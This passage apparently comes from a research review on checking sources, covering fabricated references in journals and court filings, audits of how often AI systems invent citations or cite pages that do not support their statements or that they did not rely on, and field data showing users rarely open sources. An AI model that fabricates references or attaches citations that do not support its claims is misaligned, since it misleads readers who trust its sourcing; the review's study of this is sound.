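| *GhostCite* | AI and security | 0.89% (average, 2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Computational linguistics | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
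| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedicine | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (first seven weeks of 2026) |

The audits define and search for bad references differently, so the table does not show that linguists are more careless than doctors. The trend within each row is more reliable. Topaz and colleagues say their data cannot show the cause, and that paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, may have contributed along with AI tools.

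### What a published fabrication shows

When a fabricated reference appears in print, the authors, reviewers and editors each either skipped the easiest check, searching for the title, or did it ineffectively.

Some reviewers may have tried to look up the references. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent paper with its own entry in Google Scholar, so a quick search would have seemed to confirm that it existed. Conferences also do not always verify that authors have made requested corrections, so a reviewer may have objected to a reference that the authors left in.

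Published cases do not show how often reviewers check references. A paper whose references are all real will pass whether or not anyone looks them up, so the 99.6% of recent biomedical papers without a detected fabrication are not evidence of checking. Published fabrications and quotation errors also don't show what share of such errors reviewers catch, because the ones they catch never appear in print.

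Calculating the share that reviewers catch would require counts from before and after review. Sakai and colleagues have rough counts, because some authors release their manuscripts during review. Of the manuscripts released in the submission round for the 2025 ACL conference, 30% had at least one reference that software could not match to a real paper, compared with 18% of the papers presented at the conference. For the EMNLP conference later that year, the figures were 24% and 19%. Sakai and colleagues conclude that review filters out some of these papers.

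That may be true, but the comparison is weak. Most unmatched references are false alarms. When Sakai and colleagues checked the published papers by hand, only one in ten flagged papers had a fabricated reference. Only about a sixth of the manuscripts in those rounds were public, and their authors may have been unusually careful or careless. Reviewers may also have rejected sloppy papers for other faults without looking at the references.

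### Errors planted in manuscripts

Studies that plant errors avoid this problem. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two weaknesses. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a review of how journals assess papers.

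Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. Each reviewer was sent three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of them. Training some reviewers after the first paper made little difference. The error they found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, but more than 60% of the reviewers who did not reject the paper missed it.

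Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper, which makes it more likely that someone notices an error. If three reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing an error, at least one will notice it 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). The real figure is probably lower, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to spot is often hard for the others too.

These detection rates do not carry over directly to references. A reviewer can use judgement to recognise a biased method from the manuscript alone, but has to search elsewhere to find out that a reference is fabricated. That search takes almost no judgement, so reviewers could be much better at catching fabricated references than flawed methods if they searched, but could catch none if they didn't.

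To catch a quotation error, a reviewer must find the relevant evidence in the cited source and judge whether it supports the claim. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes an experiment that tested something close to the second step alone. Reviewers read a fictitious manuscript whose results did not support its conclusions, and 68% did not notice, even though the claim and the evidence were in the same document.

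### Courts, where an opponent wants to find the mistake

Lawyers have a motive to check the other side's citations, because exposing a non-existent case weakens the other side's argument and credibility. No one involved in peer review has a comparable motive. Legal citations are also easy to test in principle, because each includes a number that should lead to a single decision. In April 2025, a federal court in Pennsylvania discussed a false citation in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*. The plaintiff's lawyer had cited a case called *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, but the number belonged to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

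*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing every year. These filings are known largely because an opponent, clerk or judge noticed something wrong, so they mostly show that somebody did check. Topaz and colleagues, by contrast, found the 2,810 biomedical papers by searching published papers for fabrications that nobody had stopped.

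Opponents sometimes catch subtler errors too. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defamation case, the defendant's lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision for a rule about what a plaintiff must prove, but the decision doesn't address that subject. The plaintiff responded about three weeks later, and Liu and colleagues cite that response as an example of how checking shifts to the other side.

This evidence doesn't show how often opponents look up citations. The list of known filings leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, and the list of published papers leaves out those that reviewers caught. An audit of a random sample of filings, like the one in *The Lancet*, would show how many fabrications opponents miss.

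According to Liu and colleagues, courts say that opponents, clerks and judges are badly placed to do this checking. American case law is spread across several databases, and commercial providers can charge up to $100 for a search. The free databases are incomplete, so a checker who fails to find a case in one cannot be sure it does not exist. In Canada, where one free database covers all the courts, a tribunal described the same check as "a simple search".

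### Time, incentives and liability

Lack of time is the most common explanation for why reviewers don't check references. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial averaged a little under two hours per paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. The papers in *GhostCite* averaged 39 references. Looking up 39 titles at a minute each would take about a third of a two-hour review, and comparing each source with the statement it supports, at three minutes each, would take all of it.

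*GhostCite* makes checking look even slower. Sixteen people needed about a month to check the 2,530 flagged references at least twice each, which is roughly 16 checks per person per working day if they worked on nothing else. But these were the hardest references in the collection. Software had already failed to find them, and proving that a paper does not exist takes longer than finding one that does. Most references take far less work, and three reviewers who divided up a list of 39 could look up all the titles in about 13 minutes each. Lack of time is a good reason for not checking whether every source in a paper supports its claim, but a weaker reason for never checking whether the sources exist.

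Incentives also explain some of the neglect. A reviewer gains nothing by finding a fabricated reference and usually loses nothing by missing one. By contrast, Sakai and colleagues note that at some conferences a reviewer who misses the deadline may have their own submissions rejected without review. In the survey for *GhostCite*, 86 of the 94 respondents said authors were primarily responsible for verifying references, and three named reviewers. About three-quarters thought peer review did little to catch errors in references. References go unchecked if authors expect reviewers to catch mistakes and reviewers assume authors already have, and Topaz told ThePrint that "most people assume someone is checking".

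Authors do not face much risk after publication either. Topaz said that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged were still uncorrected. The penalty before publication could be severe, since 60% of respondents to the survey in *GhostCite* said they would immediately reject a paper with more than five incorrect or fake citations. But few of the affected biomedical papers had even three.

When Godlee and colleagues asked some reviewers to sign their reports and others to stay anonymous, the two groups noticed about the same number of weaknesses. Making reviewers more accountable might still help, since a signature brings little liability if nobody later checks what the reviewer missed.

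Lawyers face much more serious consequences, and some still do not check. In *Mid Central Operating Engineers v. HoosierVac*, a federal court in Indiana concluded in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". In *Kaur v. Desso* (July 2025) and *Lexos Media v. Overstock.com* (February 2026), lawyers cited lack of time as a reason they had not carefully checked AI-generated citations. The threat of sanctions may still make lawyers check more often. We cannot rule that out from the 1,000 known filings, because nobody knows how many filings written with AI had citations that lawyers checked.

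Many of the filers were representing themselves. They may not know that AI tools invent cases, and they often cannot afford the commercial databases. The lawyers among the filers are closer to the reviewer of an AI report than any journal referee is, because they receive a text with its sources attached, are trained to look those sources up, and are personally responsible for what they submit. Some still filed the text without checking that the cases existed.

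## How often does a source given by an AI system fail to support the statement?

A reviewer who skips a check may be short of time or may expect to find nothing wrong. That expectation is more reasonable if the sources an AI system gives rarely fail to support its statements. Suppose each check takes three minutes and the reviewer recognises every failure. The reviewer would find a bad source about every ten minutes if 30% of sources fail, but only about every five hours if 1% fail.

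Published failure rates range from about 1% to more than 60%, largely because they measure different kinds of failure. Some sources do not exist, some exist but do not support the statement, and some support it even though the AI did not rely on them.

### Sources that do not exist

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. A language model that answers without consulting any documents writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by producing likely words. The reference can have a plausible title, authors and page numbers without matching any real publication.

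Recent models still fabricate references when they cannot search the web. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) switched off web search, asked three models for ten papers on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, and told them not to fabricate any. Two specialists looked up all 300 references and found that Grok-4 had fabricated 50% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and DeepSeek-V3 8%. Fabricated references lacked an identifier such as a DOI more often than the others (54% against 26%), so a missing identifier is a useful warning sign. But three of the 85 fabricated references had a working identifier.

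The request was hard because it asked for papers from 2020 or later. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, found that limiting the publication years reduced the share of Claude Sonnet's references that they could match to real works from 38% to 12%. They could match no more than 47.5% of any model's references under any instructions, though the models they tested were older, including GPT-4o. Some unmatched references were real. When the researchers looked up 35 uncertain ones by hand, 16 were fabricated, four were real and 15 remained uncertain.

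A model that searches the web can copy the address of a page it has just retrieved, so it invents sources much less often than a model that doesn't search, but it still invents some. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links from ten search models and research agents. If a link was dead, they checked whether the page had ever existed by looking for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. If they found no copy, they classed the link as invented. They classed 3% to 13% of links this way, depending on the model. Some of those pages may have existed without being archived, so the true rates could be lower.

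Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary search models. But the test included only two agents, and their rates differed widely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of its own, while OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%.

Software can remove most dead links before a reader sees them. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for testing links, the share of links in its answers that were dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool could not classify another fifth of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

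The lowest rate comes from ordinary use, where *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 1% to 2% of cited links were invented. The study analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also ran 1,000 prompts directly through the companies' models.

Long reference lists may be riskier. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology test, found that no tool fabricated a reference in lists of up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references, 17% of those it gave. All ten came after the eleventh place in the list, so a reviewer who checked only the first few references would have missed them.

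### Real sources that do not support the statement

In another version of their Berlin example, Wallat and colleagues have the AI cite a document about the city's nightlife. The document is real and contains the word "Berlin", but it does not include the claim that Berlin is the capital.

To measure how often this happens, researchers split a text into single statements, pair each statement with its citations, and have people or a language model judge whether the sources support it. They can then report the share of statements that are fully supported and the share of citations that support their statements. The two can differ, as in this invented answer about emperor penguins:

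| Statement | Citations | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| They are the tallest penguins | A supports it | Yes |
| They breed in Antarctica | B supports it; C is about a zoo | Yes |
| Males guard the egg for two months without eating | D gives the two months; E gives the fasting | Yes, by D and E together |
| Adults weigh up to 60 kg | F gives a maximum of 45 kg | No |
| They live for about 20 years | None | No |

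Three of the five statements (60%) are fully supported, and four of the six citations (67%) contribute support: A, B, D and E. Both numbers are needed because an AI could improve either one while making the answer worse. If it kept only citation A, all its citations would support their statements, but only one statement in five would have any support.

Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang used both measures in a 2023 audit of generative search engines, which answer questions in prose with links. The audit is a standard reference for its finding. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) summarises that finding as showing that such systems can write fluent answers without grounding the citations in the cited pages.

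The next large test was in medicine. *SourceCheckup*, a program developed at Stanford, generates medical questions, splits each AI answer into statements and uses a language model to check whether the cited pages support each one. The first version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that the program's judgements agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models on 800 questions. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

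Based on those two figures, unsupported statements appear to cluster in the same answers. If they were scattered at random, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵), rather than about half. If all the answers were about the same length, roughly 60% of the statements in the answers that weren't fully supported had no support. A reviewer who finds one bad source in an answer therefore has good reason to check the others.

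Tests of research agents in 2026 gave worse results. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write reports with sources, then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the statement. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
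|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reviewer who clicked a GPT-5.4 link and glanced at the page would almost always be reassured, but more than half the time the page did not support the statement.

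However, Onweller and colleagues scored strictly. They counted uncertain cases as failures, whereas *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a tool for tracing AI errors, gives such cases a separate "inconclusive" verdict. They also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, which is fair if the citation was meant to cover the passage but penalises one meant only for the last sentence. Both choices lower the scores, so the table probably overstates how often a careful human would reject a source.

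When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on how many times a model could use its search tools from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score for factual support fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Both models scored lowest at the highest limit, although nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine information from many pages. The scoring rule could also explain part of the fall, if reports based on more searching had more uncited sentences before each citation.

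The failure rate also depends on how a study treats partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, examined 4,649 citations that GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 made to real papers and trial records. The cited source supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong source in 15.9%. The failure rate is therefore 16% if partial support counts as support and 63% if it does not. The share of wrong sources also depended on the judge, and was 10.6% when Claude Opus judged.

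Some statements have support that the reader cannot easily find. Amani and colleagues found that the citation directly after a claim supported it for only 30% to 46% of claims. Citations elsewhere in the answer supported many others. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the system had retrieved but never cited. These percentages cover every claim in an answer, so they reflect missing citations as well as wrong ones. A reviewer who opens the nearest link would often find no support for the claim, even though the AI had retrieved a page that supports it.

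At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any retrieved page. These claims tended to be less accurate. For ChatGPT, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the nearest citation. So a missing or unhelpful source is a sign that a statement may be wrong, though not a very strong one.

Asking for exact quotations solves part of the problem. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured the share of clinical claims that came with a quotation that passed a word-for-word check. The share was 34% for GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, and about 98% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. A genuine quotation can still be irrelevant or incomplete, so these rates don't measure how often the sources support the claims.

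Language models did most of the judging in all these studies, and they make mistakes. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), the best of eight AI judges scored 0.75 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, although the researchers chose difficult cases on purpose. Any single percentage is therefore less reliable than the broad finding that sources fail to support statements far more often than links fail to work.

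### Sources that the AI did not rely on

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

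This kind of test works because an irrelevant addition to a passage should not change which source a model cites if the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues devised it for Command R+, a model built to answer from documents. They took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to other passages. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was on an unrelated subject, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The earlier estimate that up to 57% of citations are added after the fact comes from this experiment.

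That figure needs caution because it covers only answers in which the original phrase reappeared, and because the experiment had no comparison without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan added this comparison and found that a raw count can mislead. When they planted words in a passage that Qwen had already cited for another sentence, the new answer cited the passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words, it cited the passage every time. The high raw rate came entirely from choosing passages that the model already cited.

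The comparison is cleaner for passages that the model had not cited. The planted words led the model to cite these passages for 14.0% and 14.8% of statements on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on a set based on general web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model did no better, presumably because their training rewarded correct answers but not accurate citation. Two had about the same rates as the original model and one was slightly worse.

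Even these rates show only how easily matching words in a passage can lead a model to cite it. They do not show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, because ordinary sources have no planted words. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to use only the supplied passages might be following its instructions when it cites the altered one, since that passage does contain words from the answer.

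Another approach is to remove a source and see what changes. For ProvenAI, Faizan and Alharthi gave a model ten passages, recorded its answer, then removed each passage in turn and generated the answer again. The influence of a passage is

0.8 × (change in the words of the answer) + 0.2 × (change in the set of citations)

where each change runs from 0, for identical, to 1, for completely different. In their worked example, the model had to say whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly identified both as American and cited the right two passages. According to the test, however, one of the cited passages had only weak influence, while seven uncited passages had strong influence.

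The example shows how the method works but is weaker evidence for the result. The average influence of the ten passages was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so even the passage labelled "weak" must have scored at least 0.65. It was labelled weak only because the cutoff for each question depends on the median score. Removing almost any passage changed most of the words in the answer, but that may be because this small model's wording was unstable, not because it relied on every passage. The test requires 11 answers per question, so Faizan and Alharthi turned it off when they ran the system on 7,405 questions. They therefore have no overall rate.

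Removal tests can also miss passages that the model used. If two passages contain the same fact, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used both. Changing the fact in a cited passage, as Ozturk and Aydiner did in the five cases described earlier, tests reliance more directly, but someone has to write a suitable false version for each source.

### Have failures become rarer, and would reviewers relax?

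Invented sources have become much rarer in systems that search. In the 2024 version of the SourceCheckup study, only 40% to 70% of the links given by models without web access were valid. In 2026, Amani and colleagues found that 1% to 2% of links were invented. Most of that improvement seems to come from searching, since GPT-5.3 still fabricated more than a quarter of its references when citing from memory.

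There is no comparable evidence that sources now support AI systems' statements more often. Nearly half of the answers lacked full support from their sources, both for GPT-4 with search in 2024 and for GPT-4o with search in 2025. The 2026 studies report higher failure rates, but they used harder tasks and different scoring, so they do not show that models got worse. Comparisons within one study are fairer, and newer models were not consistently better in those either. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

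If unsupported statements become rare, reviewers will probably check less. At a failure rate of 30%, a reviewer who opens ten randomly chosen sources has only a 3% chance of finding nothing wrong. At 3%, the chance is 74%. Most reviewers who opened ten sources would then find no problems, and it would be natural for them to open fewer next time. These studies did not test how reviewers respond, but Onweller and colleagues warn that working links to relevant pages may already create "a false sense of trust".

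Reviewers could check less and still leave fewer errors if sources failed less often. At a failure rate of 30%, a report with 40 statements has 12 unsupported ones, and a reviewer who catches about a quarter of them, as in the earlier calculation, leaves nine. At a failure rate of 3%, the report has about one unsupported statement, even if nobody checks. However, readers who have stopped expecting errors may rely on that one statement more heavily than they would have on any of the nine.

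## How often do people open the sources an AI system gives?

Nearly everyone who uses AI chatbots says they verify answers at least sometimes, but records of user behavior show much less checking. In the best-known field study, Google users clicked a source in about 1% of AI summaries. These studies cover the general public, students and people searching for papers, and hardly any of the evidence comes from people whose job is to review a text.

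### What people say they do

In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did.

The 947 people include everyone between "never" and "always", so someone who verifies one answer in a hundred counts the same as someone who verifies 99. Other answers suggest that many are nearer the lower end. Respondents' agreement that they often double-check AI responses averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale, only slightly above the midpoint. They were about neutral (3.1) on whether they skip fact-checking unless something seems obviously false.

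People can also verify an answer without using its sources. The most common methods were searching online for more information, reviewing the sources the AI gave, and seeing what other people had said about the topic. A separate search can show that a statement is true, but not that the cited source supports it.

Much of the research on AI advice doesn't examine whether people check it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of how people handle such advice, and only six examined verification. Most recorded whether people relied on a wrong answer, which doesn't show whether they tried to check it. Blanchard and colleagues suggest recording behaviour directly, including whether people consult the sources.

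### Hovering and clicking

In many AI systems, hovering over a source marker opens a preview, and clicking the marker opens the source. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, recorded both actions while 12 undergraduates used nine AI systems. They told the students to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, but did not mention the references. Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the most engagement, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%.

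These students had to judge accuracy, so their task was closer to a reviewer's than ordinary chatbot use is. But their verdicts had no consequences, and they could have answered some of the questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, from what they learned at school. The paper also does not define its rates, which matters because ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If the students clicked a reference in 12% of answers, they opened nothing in about seven out of eight answers. If they clicked 12% of all references, they opened about one per answer on average, which would be a reasonable spot check.

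People open sources less often outside the laboratory. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. About 12,600 of their 68,900 Google searches produced an AI summary. They clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages and an ordinary search result in another 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked a result in 15% of visits.

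Pew Research Center may have missed some clicks on sources. It recorded only the first three links in each summary, and it collected the summaries by rerunning the searches in April, by which time some had probably changed. It may also have counted some clicks that weren't on sources, because it attributed to the summary any click on a page that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results. Even if it missed half the clicks, the rate would be only 2%.

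An experiment shows that the summaries themselves reduce clicking. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), more than 1,000 Americans installed a browser extension that hid Google's AI summaries from a randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked through to 0.38 outside pages per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. Seeing the summary also raised the share of searches that ended without a click to an outside page from 54% to 72%. Agarwal (2026) reports slightly larger effects in a later abstract.

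These figures include clicks anywhere on the results page, so they are much higher than the 1% for links inside the summary. People can have checked at most 28% of the summaries by opening a page directly from the results, and many of those clicks probably had nothing to do with checking. People given an answer with sources open fewer pages than people given only a list of links, presumably because the answer is often all they wanted.

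In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of about 259,000 queries to two tools built by the Allen Institute for AI, from February to August 2025. One tool, ScholarQA, writes reports with citations for their claims. Clicking a citation opens a card with supporting excerpts and a link to the paper's page on an academic search engine. Users followed at least one such link in 5.5% of the reports that a language model rated as high quality and 3.8% of those it rated as low quality. The other tool, PaperFinder, returns lists of papers, and users followed a link from at least 15% of them.

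Only about one ScholarQA report in 20 led anyone to a paper's page. Some users may have checked a claim against the excerpt on the card without opening the page, and this figure doesn't count them. The rate at which users opened the cards rose by 27% between their first query and their fourth. Haddad and colleagues conclude that users discover they can verify claims this way, but part of the increase could be because people who lose interest in the tool never reach a fourth query.

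Low rates also occur outside AI. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) draws on a month of reading logs from English Wikipedia in spring 2019. Readers clicked a reference in 0.29% of page views, or about one in 350. The rate was 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices. Desktop readers hovered more often, resting the cursor on a footnote for more than a second in 1.4% of page views. During the month, no reader clicked on 93% of the 24 million web addresses that Wikipedia cited.

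Wikipedia has so many readers that even this tiny rate produces a lot of clicks. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on how people read the site, puts the number at more than 14 million in a month. An article with 100,000 views would have about 290 in which someone opened a reference, and any of those readers could correct a mistake for everyone who came later. An AI answer often has only one reader. If that person does not open the source, probably nobody will, so the same click rate leaves far more errors uncorrected.

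### Reading

A click shows that someone opened a source, but not that they found the relevant passage or compared it with the statement. Eye tracking could show how much of this they did. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) followed the gaze of 36 people through ten search tasks on imitation Google pages with an AI summary at the top. Participants engaged significantly more with the summary than with the ordinary results below it. But the researchers had removed the source links from the summaries because the links caused problems with the eye-tracking equipment, so the study doesn't show whether people look at an AI's sources.

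*The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews*, a report from the marketing newsletter Growth Memo, describes 70 American searchers who carried out eight set tasks and came across about 400 AI summaries. In this study, 19% of mobile users and 7.4% of desktop users clicked a citation. The median searcher scrolled through only 30% of a summary, according to Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews*. Anyone who stops there is unlikely to notice a source attached to a later statement.

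### Why the rates differ so much

The rates in these studies run from 0.29% to 94.7%, mainly because they are shares of different things:

| Study | Action | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Verify some answers, by any method | 94.7% | People |
| Growth Memo | Click a citation in an AI summary | 7.4% (desktop), 19% (mobile) | People |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Click a reference in ChatGPT | About 12% | Not defined |
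| Haddad and colleagues | Follow a link from a ScholarQA report to a paper's page | 3.8% to 5.5% | Reports |
| Pew Research Center | Click a link in an AI summary | 1% | Visits to pages with a summary |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Click a reference in Wikipedia | 0.29% | Page views |

The same person's habits can produce very different numbers, depending on whether a study counts people, answers or links. Suppose someone reads 50 AI answers in a month, each with eight links, and opens two links in each of two answers. A survey would count them among the 94.7% because they sometimes check, but they opened a source in 4% of the answers and opened 1% of the links.

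The two studies of Google's summaries may nearly agree, although their figures in the table look far apart. The 70 searchers saw an average of 5.7 summaries each. Someone with a 1% chance of clicking a source in each summary would have about a 5.6% chance of doing so at least once (1 − 0.99^5.7), which is close to the 7.4% for desktop users. The 19% for mobile users would require a 3.6% chance per summary, but in a study this small, three or four unusually curious people could explain the difference.

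The most useful figure for an AI report with a source on every statement would be the share of statements whose source the reader opened. None of the rates in the table clearly measures this, although the ChatGPT rate might be close.

### Why people check, and why they often don't

Respondents to the survey by Warren and colleagues could choose several reasons for double-checking. The most common was to make sure the information was accurate for their own use (58.5%), followed by checking its accuracy before sharing it (52.2%), testing how accurate the AI was (39.8%) and the importance of the subject (38.9%). The second reason is encouraging, because a reviewer always handles text that other people will use.

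The same researchers interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, who also gave reasons for not checking. One would click a source, but probably not when "in a rush", because checking meant extra work. Another had followed links to websites that were fake or did not exist. Showing the AI's confidence could also discourage checking. One participant took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified the answer.

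There is little behavioural evidence on whether people check sources more when the stakes are high, though it seems obvious that they would. The interviewees mentioned health questions and academic work as cases where sources would be especially useful. None of the studies reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues compared checking on high-stakes and low-stakes topics. Warren and colleagues varied the topic in a later experiment, but measured what people thought of the answers, not whether they opened a source. Growth Memo reports that people scrolled further through summaries on serious subjects, with an average depth of 52% for health. But the average was 54% for do-it-yourself and how-to questions, so people may read further when they need the details.

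It is also hard to tell from click data whether readers doubt what they read. On Wikipedia, readers clicked references more than twice as often on short articles as on comparable long ones (0.68% of views against 0.27%), and more often on low-quality articles than on good ones. When an article grew substantially, its click rate fell. Readers may distrust short, poor articles, but Piccardi and colleagues think they more often open a reference because the article lacks the information they want. In the ScholarQA logs, by contrast, better reports got more clicks. This would be odd if researchers clicked mainly out of doubt, and it suggests that many click because they have found a paper worth reading. A click is therefore weak evidence of checking, and the already low click rates must include some clicks by people who were not checking anything.

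Not clicking can also be the right decision. Suppose, for illustration, that opening a source and comparing it with the answer takes one minute, 10% of answers are wrong, and the comparison exposes half of the wrong ones. Each check then has a 5% chance of preventing a mistake, so checking is worthwhile only if a mistake would be worse than losing 20 minutes (1 ÷ 0.05). Few people would be harmed that much by being wrong about autumn leaves, but a wrong drug dose could do far more harm. Readers who already know the answer have less reason to check because they are less likely to be misled.

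This excuse is weaker for reviewers, because a false statement they miss harms everyone who relies on the text. A reviewer who considers only their own time will check too little.

### How little of this concerns professional reviewers

None of these studies set out to observe professional reviewers. Piccardi and colleagues excluded Wikipedia's editors, the people most likely to check a reference as part of their work. The ScholarQA and PaperFinder logs are closer to professional use, but their users were looking for information or help with their own writing, and some were evidently students. The 30 reviewers in the *GhostCite* survey described how they handle references in submitted papers, not in AI reports, and nobody observed them doing it.

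Professional reviewers might open more sources than Google users do, because finding mistakes is their job, or fewer if they trust their own knowledge of the field.

How many bad statements a reviewer catches depends heavily on how many sources they open. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who opened half the sources caught 27% of the bad statements. With the other steps unchanged, a reviewer who opened only 12% would catch about 6% (0.12 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9).

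## Do sources make people believe AI answers they have not checked?

If people open few of the sources an AI system gives, the effect of the unopened ones matters. They might leave readers no worse off than an answer without sources would. Or they might make the answer look supported, so that readers accept errors they would otherwise have questioned.

Experiments seem to disagree on whether sources make people believe AI answers they have not checked. In some, links or citations raised trust in the answers although hardly anyone looked at the sources. In another, people accepted fewer wrong answers when links were included. The results are easier to reconcile if we separate what people say they trust from what they do, and ask whether the source could have exposed the error. Most participants were members of the public recruited online, and none of the experiments tested professional reviewers.

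### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they trust an answer. Reliance is behaviour, such as giving the AI's answer as one's own. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) distinguishes attitudinal measures of trust from behavioural measures of reliance. People's reliance can differ from their trust. Someone may trust a chatbot and still look up a drug dose, or distrust it and copy its answer because a deadline is near. The researchers who edited AI text with PaperTrail, described earlier, showed a mismatch between trust and reliance.

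A reviewer should accept AI statements that are right and reject those that are wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Accepting a wrong statement is overreliance, so more trust or reliance is not good in itself. An explanation can reveal that an AI output is wrong, and then it should reduce trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on AI systems that explain their outputs, notes that many studies assume explanations should increase trust. Sources, too, should reduce trust when they reveal an error. If they raise trust in right and wrong answers alike, they make the AI more persuasive without helping readers spot errors.

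### What a citation does when nobody looks at it

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice through a website that cut the answers to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one citation or five. Each citation was a bracketed number, and hovering over it showed a web address. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

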